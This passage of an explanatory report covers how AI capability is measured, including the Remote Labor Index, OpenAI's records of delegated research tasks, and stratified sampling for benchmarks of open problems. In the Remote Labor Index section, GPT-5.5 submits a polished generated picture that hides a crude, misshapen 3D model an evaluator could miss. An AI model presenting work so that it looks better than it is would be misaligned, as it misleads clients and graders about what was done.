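The grading also affected which side of the frontier a task fell on. Graders who didn't know the right brand scored the recommendations for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 18 to 25 percent higher than those without it, and scored higher even when their answers were wrong. If the researchers had graded the brand case only on how well people argued, as they graded some of the shoe tasks, AI would have seemed to help with every task.

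The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's advice. They were working on a familiar kind of problem, with their bonuses partly at stake, yet many relied on the model when they shouldn't have. This supports Gans's assumption that workers can't tell which tasks are risky, at least when they have little experience with a new tool.

The journal version came out in 2026, but its experiments used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears, and current models may well solve the brand case. But recent tests of whole pieces of work still find weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong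 measured the quality of the models' work, so the result doesn't show whether people still do worse on some tasks when they use AI.

### How the Remote Labor Index collected its projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects on their own. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam, built it from work that professionals had already done. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website, and excluded about 20 that didn't suit a standard test. They then advertised a job in each remaining category and bought 550 samples of past work from 358 freelancers, for an average of $41 per sample.

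The checks that followed eliminated more than half of these samples. Mazeika and colleagues also added some projects they found online or commissioned, which brought the final set to 240 projects in 23 categories. Each has a brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

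An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. RLI calls the share of projects on which an agent succeeds the *automation rate*.

### What the filter leaves out

RLI excludes work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team. It also leaves out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and products that evaluators can't view in a browser, such as desktop applications. It is hard to say whether these exclusions raise or lower the score.

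Another exclusion clearly lowers the scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories entirely because AI could already do many of those projects. Humanity's Last Exam dropped individual questions that a model had solved, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't filter projects this way, so regression to the mean doesn't affect their scores.

Suppose writing would have made up 10 percent of a broader set, and AI could do 80 percent of that writing at the time of both scores. A score of 2.5 percent on the other projects would become about 10 percent overall (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 80), and a score of 41.3 percent would become about 45 percent. Excluding writing would therefore make the earlier score about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but hardly change the later one. It would also make progress look faster, because the score would rise more than 16-fold on RLI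 but only about four-fold on the broader set.

The mix of the remaining projects doesn't match the market either. Mazeika and colleagues advertised once per category, regardless of how much work clients buy in it. They note that software makes up a larger share of actual Upwork jobs than of the category list. AI is relatively good at software, so a set weighted by number of jobs would probably have produced higher scores. The final set also has no accounting and bookkeeping projects, although that category wasn't excluded.

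Mazeika and colleagues call the set "highly representative" of remote knowledge work. That is fair for project length, since the projects took about as long as jobs in a random sample from Upwork, but harder to defend for the kinds of work. The freelancers also chose which projects to sell. If they sold their better work, as people usually do when asked for samples, AI had to match a higher standard than clients normally get.

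### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models in July 2026. In November, Anthropic published more scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Spending per project |
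|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Average of $2.34 across all agents, never above $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Up to $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Up to $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to $150 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | — |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | — |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | — |

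With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3 percent is about six points, so chance can't explain the rise. Better models are only part of the cause, because the set-ups also changed. In 2025, one of the set-ups stopped after an hour by default. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also checked the work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. Measuring how much of the rise came from the models would require running a 2025 model with the 2026 set-up.

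The July figure for Fable 5 also shows how to report an incomplete test. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the run after 218 projects, and the first published rate was 16.1 percent. If Fable 5 had succeeded on all 22 missing projects, the rate would have been about 24 percent. The Center for AI Safety also gave the rate if it had failed all 22, which was 14.6 percent and still higher than any other model's, so readers could see that the missing projects didn't affect the ranking.

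Judging success becomes harder as the work improves. In 2025, evaluators needed an average of only 11 minutes to judge the work because many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one. Newer AI models make subtler mistakes. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator could have missed without opening it.

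The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the 6.3 percent from human judges. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them, but its scores can't be used as automation rates.

### Which projects agents complete

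In 2025 the few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Agents did badly on work that they had to check by looking at it or using it, such as architecture and games. According to the July update, none of Fable 5's versions of the three projects it describes in detail (the ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan) would be acceptable as finished work. The update gives no success rates by category. Such rates would have meant little in 2025, when there were only six successes, but with about 99 they would be informative for the larger categories, and a design studio could learn much more from them than from the average.

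The update breaks down success by how long each project took a professional. Time horizons rest on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, but in RLI, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that a professional can transcribe music quickly but AI still can't do it, while models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

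Length can still matter within one kind of work. The Center for AI Safety accepts that coding tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The same could be true within animation or architecture, but the overall figures might not show it if the kinds of work that suit AI happen to take people longer. A manager could reasonably use working time to compare two programming tasks, but not to compare a programming task with a piece of music.

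### OpenAI's records of research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the tasks that the company's own researchers give to AI agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

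If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, an average of 46 percent would mean that 39 percent of the tasks were monitoring. If that share rose to 60 percent, the average would rise to about 57 percent, even if the agents hadn't improved.

TechRadar, which published Udinmwen's article, summarised the result as agents completing 46 percent of multi-hour research jobs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) more precisely says 46 percent of *delegated* tasks. The difference matters because researchers choose what to delegate and keep some work for themselves when they expect an agent to fail at it.

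Here is an invented example in which a team has 100 tasks of each kind every month:

| Kind of task | Agent's success rate in March | Agent's success rate in October |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% |
| Moderate | 30% | 65% |
| Hard | 5% | 20% |

In March the team delegates only the routine tasks, and the agent's recorded success rate is 80 percent. By October the agent is good enough that the team delegates the moderate tasks too. It completes 95 of the routine tasks and 65 of the moderate ones, or 160 out of 200. The rate is still 80 percent, even though the agent has improved at everything and completes twice as many tasks. If the team had delegated all 300 tasks in both months, the success rate would have risen from 38 to 60 percent.

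The recorded success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent. If the team had delegated all 300 tasks in March and then learned to delegate only the routine ones, its success rate would have risen from 38 to 80 percent with the same agent.

People also delegate tasks they expect to fail, because a failed attempt may take little of their time. If writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour, and a success saves three hours, delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in six. That may be why OpenAI's researchers still delegate a kind of coding task that agents fail three times out of four. If checking the result took two hours, the chance of success would need to be at least two in three.

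The rise from 23 to 46 percent may therefore not be an accurate measure of how much the agents improved. OpenAI compared tasks of similar length, which rules out a shift towards shorter tasks, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. There is some evidence that people have become more ambitious. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a move from short exchanges with chatbots to long tasks that agents carry out independently. If researchers also gave agents harder two-to-four-hour tasks in October than in March, the agents improved more than the rate suggests.

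Other evidence also points to real improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested public models on skills used in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these skills are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count. The 46 percent covers only tasks that agents completed without help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over six months needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

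### What each kind of evidence can show

The BCG experiment is the only one of the three that can show how AI affected people's performance, because it randomly assigned which consultants could use AI. OpenAI's records have no comparison group. eWeek reports that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, as their use of the company's coding agent grew. But the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agent. However, an experiment like BCG's covers few tasks and takes a long time, and models have changed enormously since the consultants used GPT-4.

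RLI is better for following progress, because testers can give every new model the same 240 projects. It also includes projects that no sensible client would yet have given to an AI, which is why the measured success rate could be as low as 2.5 percent. OpenAI's researchers would probably have stopped delegating a kind of task long before its success rate fell that far. But every RLI project comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, so RLI doesn't test whether an AI can find out what the client wants, which people often have to do first at work.

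Usage records include vague requests and half-finished projects, and a company can update them every month. They are the best guide to how often an agent will complete the kind of task staff already give it, which a manager needs to know to plan next month's work. Anthropic, which publishes reports on how people use Claude, argues that success rates give a more accurate picture of which tasks AI might automate. That is true of the tasks people already give AI, but if a task never appears in the records, AI may be unable to do it, or nobody may have tried.

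## How to build a test that shows the shape of a model's abilities

The consulting experiment, the freelance projects and OpenAI's records all depended on somebody's choice of tasks. Survey statisticians routinely avoid this problem by listing a whole population, sorting it into groups and sampling at random from each group. A tester who does the same with research problems or office tasks gets a profile of the model's abilities across the groups, with a known margin of error, and can combine the groups' results into a fair overall rate.

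### Deciding what to find out

A tester can find out whether a model can ever do something by putting a lot of effort into a few well-chosen problems, since one success is enough to show that it can. Finding out how often the model succeeds requires a random sample of problems. Finding out where it fails usually takes the most effort, because the tester needs enough problems of every kind to compare the kinds.

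Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would prove. They point to an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Because they were answering different questions, enthusiasts saw months of expert work finished in days, while critics saw something well below what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

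### From a population to a list

Next, the tester defines the target population precisely enough that two people would agree on what belongs to it. "Open problems in mathematics" is too vague, but "conjectures left open in mathematics papers posted from February to June 2026" would do. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) points out that the population and the sampling design determine what, if anything, the results apply to beyond the items tested.

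The tester then needs a sampling frame. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) built one from recent papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post new work. Their software extracted passages marked as conjectures, and a small AI model judged whether the authors were really posing each one as open. This produced 3,030 conjectures from 1,675 papers. The team dropped 769 because the paper's main subject wasn't mathematics, and a stronger model rejected another 337, which left 1,924.

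A tester should also publish a list of what the frame omits. This one leaves out almost everything posed before 2026, questions that authors didn't label as conjectures, and any conjectures that the AI filters rejected by mistake. A mathematician could check a random hundred of the rejected candidates to see how common such mistakes are.

Written descriptions of a frame are often incomplete. Li audited ten benchmarks and found that five had restrictions their documentation didn't fully describe. One of the five, which tests predictions of which papers cite which, evaluates a paper from 2019 only if it has at least six references inside the data set. Publishing the code that builds the frame, as Jenne and colleagues did, lets outsiders find such rules.

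### Sorting the list into strata

The tester divides the frame into strata, grouping problems on which the model is likely to have a similar chance of success. For research problems, the most useful features for grouping are probably the field, the kind of task (such as proving a general statement or finding a counterexample), how much people have already worked on the problem, and the form of the answer.

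Two existing tests show how much earlier effort on a problem can matter. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on conjectures about number sequences. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random 100. On the 68 famous conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom used, it resolved none with a budget of $300 each. Both tests required Lean proofs and allowed no human help. A tester who put both kinds of conjecture in one stratum would get a success rate that was badly wrong for each kind.

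Effort is hard to measure, though. Adamczewski counted references to each sequence and found that 47 percent of the conjectures were about sequences whose encyclopedia entries listed no references. But a paper can mention a sequence without discussing the conjecture about it. Asking specialists whether they know of serious attempts would be slower but more accurate.

Every extra feature multiplies the number of strata. Five fields, two kinds of task, three levels of effort and two forms of answer would make 60 strata, so a test of 200 problems would have only three or four in each. The tester therefore has to stratify by only the few features that seem most likely to affect success.

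### Letting chance choose

Within each stratum, a computer picks the problems at random, and the tester publishes the method so that others can repeat the draw. Even mild selection, such as letting an expert replace a few dull problems with better ones, can cause lasting bias in the results.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed the effect of biased sampling using conversations in which users had rated every AI response. They drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. Larger samples didn't reduce the error, and their narrower confidence intervals contained the true average less often.

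### Fixing the rules before the first run

Before running the test, the tester fixes the budget, the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring. In OEIS Open, the share of conjectures that models resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. A tester could therefore raise a disappointing score by spending more on the same model.

The tools a model is given can also affect its results. Jenne and colleagues allowed web search in their first round of attempts, but removed it for later rounds because some responses seemed more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem. This was sensible in an exploratory study, but it means nobody can tell how much of the difference between rounds came from removing search. Trial runs on problems outside the sample, which Kapoor and colleagues recommend, help a tester find such faults early.

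The scoring rules should cover awkward cases, such as a correct answer to a misprinted question, a partial solution or an interrupted run. The tester then publishes the outcome and cost of every attempt, much as the mathematicians' advisory group asked laboratories to do for results they release.

### An example with 200 problems

Suppose a tester has a frame of 10,000 open problems and divides it by two features: whether people have worked on the problem seriously, and whether it asks for an example or a general proof. The tester draws 50 problems from each of the four strata and gives a model one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. The 200 attempts cost at most $60,000, not counting the cost of checking the answers. Here are some invented results:

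| Stratum | Problems in the frame | Share of the frame | Solved out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little earlier work, example wanted | 3,000 | 30% | 20 | 40% | 26–55% |
| Little earlier work, proof wanted | 5,500 | 55% | 10 | 20% | 10–34% |
| Serious earlier work, example wanted | 500 | 5% | 5 | 10% | 3–22% |
| Serious earlier work, proof wanted | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |

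Weighting each rate by its stratum's share of the frame gives 0.30 × 40 + 0.55 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.10 × 0 = 23.5 percent, with a margin of error of about seven points. The raw rate, 35 out of 200, is lower, at 17.5 percent, because half of the test comes from the two hardest strata, which make up only 15 percent of the frame.

The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method. For five successes in 50, the lower limit is about 3 percent, the true success rate at which five or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit is about 22 percent, the rate at which five or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. The simple standard-error formula gives 2 to 18 percent, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals fail on small tests. It recommends either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson method, which gives 4 to 21 percent here. The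 Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider because the method is conservative.

### What 50 problems can and can't tell apart

The gap between 20 successes and five is far too large to be luck, so the tester can conclude that the model does better on neglected problems that ask for an example than on well-studied ones. The gap between ten successes and five is weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time if the two strata had the same true rate. A stratum would need about 14 successes to differ clearly from one with five. Even the gap between five and zero falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

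A tester would need about 200 problems in each stratum to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 10 and 20 percent. At $300 an attempt, four such strata would cost $240,000. A test with 50 problems per stratum can therefore show large differences in ability, such as a success rate of 40 percent in one area and almost zero in another, but not small ones.

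Giving two models the same problems, as Miller recommends, makes a comparison somewhat more precise. Suppose one model solves five of the 50, and another solves the same five plus five more. The models then differ on only five problems, and the second model solves all of them. If the models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that the same model solved all five. This is better evidence than the same scores on unrelated sets of problems, but it isn't conclusive.

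One attempt per problem also can't show whether the model would fail the same problems again. To find out, the tester could pick ten problems at random from each stratum and run the model on each one four more times, which would cost another $48,000.

Some testers want a finer profile than they can afford. Kawano and colleagues describe a way to estimate rates for small strata by borrowing information from the others:

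estimate = γ × (the stratum's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (the rate predicted from other strata), where γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

Here d is the square of the standard error of the stratum's rate, and σ is how far true rates typically are from the prediction. Suppose a model solves one of five problems in a stratum, and the prediction from the other strata is 40 percent. The standard error is about 18 points. If σ is 10 points, γ is 0.24 and the estimate is about 35 percent. This kind of smoothing improved the estimates on two data sets where every outcome was known. But if the model has a weakness in that stratum, smoothing will partly hide it, so a tester should also publish the unsmoothed rates.

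### Oversampling important problems

Well-studied problems that ask for an example make up 5 percent of the frame above, so a simple random sample of 200 would include only about ten of them. If the model solved one of those ten, the confidence interval for its success rate would run from near zero to 45 percent. Mathematicians care about this stratum, and drawing 50 problems from it gives the tester a useful estimate.

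To undo the oversampling, the tester divides each success by the problem's chance of selection. Each problem in this stratum had a one-in-ten chance, so each success stands for ten problems. In the other three strata, a success stands for 60, 110 and 20 problems, in the order of the table. The estimated number of problems the model would solve in the whole frame is therefore

20 × 60 + 10 × 110 + 5 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 2,350,

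or 23.5 percent of 10,000, as before. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Oversampling makes the total slightly less precise. If the tester had drawn from each stratum in proportion to its size, the margin of error would have been under six points instead of about seven.

A tester can use the same method to include famous problems, such as every remaining Millennium Prize Problem. Because each of these is certain to be selected, it counts exactly once in the total. Readers can then see how the model did on problems they have heard of, and those problems barely affect the overall rate.

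### Keeping a test useful

To keep models from learning the answers to tasks with known solutions, the tester can keep the tasks secret, publish the scores immediately, and release the tasks after retiring them. For open problems, drawing new ones is better, because keeping a proof secret would deprive mathematicians of a theorem. Jenne and colleagues' collection suits this because they update it every week. But a conjecture posted four months ago may be open only because nobody has had time to try it, so recent conjectures need their own stratum.

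The tester also has to remove problems that somebody solved before the model's training cutoff, and check again just before the run. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes attempts on 100 problems in geometric analysis, eight of which had already been solved, though the original list marked only three of those as solved. On the 87 clear problems that were still open, the model succeeded nine times, although it had given every problem at least a 50 percent chance. A tester therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own forecasts to decide which problems to include.

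Adding and removing problems may make the test harder or easier. The tester can detect such changes with *anchor items*, which stay the same from one version to the next. Suppose last year's model scored 30 percent on the whole test and solved 20 of 50 hidden anchor items. This year's model also scores 30 percent on the whole new version, but solves 30 of the same anchors. The new model is probably better, and the rest of the test has become harder. For open problems, where anchors can't stay secret for long, the tester can instead run last year's model on this year's problems.

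Human baselines help readers interpret a model's success rate. Morris and colleagues, whose jaggedness profiles depend on such baselines, note that people and models both use tools in practice, which could change the comparison substantially. The tester should therefore give people the same items, tools and time limits as the model, as far as possible. Open problems have no human success rate, but a tester could pay specialists to spend one day on each of 20 problems from a neglected stratum. If they solved eight, the model's 40 percent success rate in that stratum would match that of specialists given a day per problem.

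### Existing tests that sample work systematically

Most tests of AI agents don't represent work as a whole. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. By their measure, management work is 88 percent digital, but only 1.4 percent of the benchmark tasks are management tasks. Legal work is 70 percent digital and makes up 0.3 percent of the benchmark tasks.

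SWE-bench's 2,294 programming tasks, taken from real code repositories, involve only 13 percent of the catalogue's broad categories of work. Even to estimate how well a model does on software in general, a tester would need to draw repositories at random and then draw tasks at random from each.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) touches 47.8 percent of the categories, one of the highest figures. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. The public version has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation. If a model did acceptable work on three out of five, the confidence interval for that occupation would run from 15 to 95 percent. GDPval can therefore support an overall score, but not a reliable profile by occupation.

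*OccuBench* (2026) covers 100 kinds of professional task, but it drops tasks that AI always or never solved and keeps the hardest remaining version of each. This helps rank models but removes the areas of complete success or failure that a profile of their abilities should show.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) came much closer to covering a whole population of tasks. They began with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to find 11,768 for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. They wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks and collected answers from 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the job rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. By July 2026 the study had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

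Raters judged 60 percent of the answers usable without edits. The rate ranged from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69.0 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. It was only about 6.6 points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long, so the kind of work is probably a better basis than task length for dividing a test into groups.

Repair work ranked highest because of how Mertens and colleagues selected tasks. They excluded purely physical tasks, so the 69 percent describes repairers' written work, not their repairs. They also excluded tasks that require opening files or dealing repeatedly with other people. The raters picked tasks from a list instead of receiving them at random, and the published rates by type of job combine old and new models. A firm can't use those rates to profile a current model, but it could build a profile by testing that model on the same tasks.

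Microsoft's *ADeLe* rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of 18 abilities, such as attention or domain knowledge. A model's score for an ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Comparing a new task's ratings with these scores predicted success or failure with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Microsoft also found that the same model could score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another, because the tests differed in what they required. Such ratings could help define strata, but a tester would still need a random sample to find out how common each kind of task is.

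### A random sample of recent conjectures

For research mathematics, Jenne and colleagues' study is the closest to the design described here. They drew 200 papers at random from their sampling frame and one conjecture at random from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200. Sol Pro, a more powerful version, tried the conjectures Sol had left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unresolved after that. Each later model could read the previous failed attempt.

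| Round | Model | Conjectures attempted | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

Together the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. Of those, 84 percent, or about 105, passed a review by another copy of the same model. If all 105 are right, the success rate is about 52 percent, but no expert checked them, so the true rate could be much lower. The rounds also can't be used to rank the models, because each later model was given only the problems earlier ones had failed to solve.

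Jenne and colleagues chose not to stratify because they wanted results that reflected recent mathematics as a whole, without giving extra weight to small fields. They could have stratified and still got such results by weighting, as in the example with 10,000 problems. Their own sample also needs weights to give a rate for conjectures instead of papers, because a conjecture from a paper with ten of them was a tenth as likely to be selected as a paper's only conjecture.

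### Objections to random sampling

Nobody has a complete list of open problems to sample from, but a tester can use narrower lists and name them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) draws on sources including the Erdős problems, the encyclopedia of number sequences, recent papers, a notebook of unsolved problems in group theory and a list of open quantum problems. A tester could treat each source as a stratum. Nobody can say, however, how much weight each list deserves in a total for "mathematics". With the rates in the invented example, different weights could produce any total from 0 to 40 percent. The rates for each stratum don't depend on the weights, which is a good reason to report them first.

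A random draw may also consist mostly of trivial or badly stated questions, and Jenne and colleagues' results partly support this concern. About 60 percent of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds were standard ones that a specialist would try early on. One answer refuted a conjecture with a single-point graph, a case that whoever posed it probably never meant to include. A tester can screen for such faults under written rules before the draw, and count answers that exploit a misstatement separately from real solutions. Some faults will still get through, because people often notice a missing condition only when an answer exploits it. If most recent conjectures really are easy, though, the tester should report that as a fact about the population.

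It takes an expert to recognise an important problem, but experts can rate the problems before a random draw instead of choosing them, and the ratings can be used to group the problems into strata. Experts needn't rate all 10,000 problems. A tester could draw 1,000 at random, ask two mathematicians to rate each one, and then draw the final 200 from the rated groups. At five minutes a problem, this would take each mathematician about 83 hours. Experts will still disagree, and a problem that looks dull today may turn out to matter, so the strata would reflect only informed opinion about importance.

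A more practical objection is that experts may need days to check a long proof. Lean removes most of this work for problems that can be stated in it. The models Adamczewski tested resolved conjectures at an average cost of $6 to $10 each, and a computer checked every proof. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's 147 accepted solutions with a second program, the total fell only to 144. But some of the formal statements probably don't match the original conjectures.

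For ordinary written proofs, a tester can combine an AI judge with a small expert check. Kawano and colleagues describe the standard method, which adds a correction to the judge's average:

estimate = average AI grade on all answers + average of (expert grade − AI grade) on a random subset.

Suppose an AI judge accepts 30 percent of the answers to a simple random sample of 200 problems. Experts check 40 of the answers at random, overturn four acceptances and agree with the judge on the rest. The correction is −4/40, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated success rate is 20 percent. The experts check only a fifth of the answers, but checking so few adds a margin of error of about nine points. This method saves the least expert work when the judge is least reliable.

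### Reading a headline count of solved problems

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Tao's description of AI's record on long lists of problems: "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." A reader who sees a new count of solved problems can check:

- **Attempts:** how many problems the developer tried, and how many runs each received.
- **Choice:** who picked the problems, and whether they did so before seeing any results.
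- **Population:** which list the problems came from, and what it leaves out.
- **Scoring:** whether the count includes partial, previously published or unintended solutions, and who checked them.
- **Resources:** what the failures cost as well as the successes, and how much people helped.
- **Profile:** the success rate for each kind of problem, with an interval.
- **Comparison:** how older models, other developers' models or people did on the same problems.
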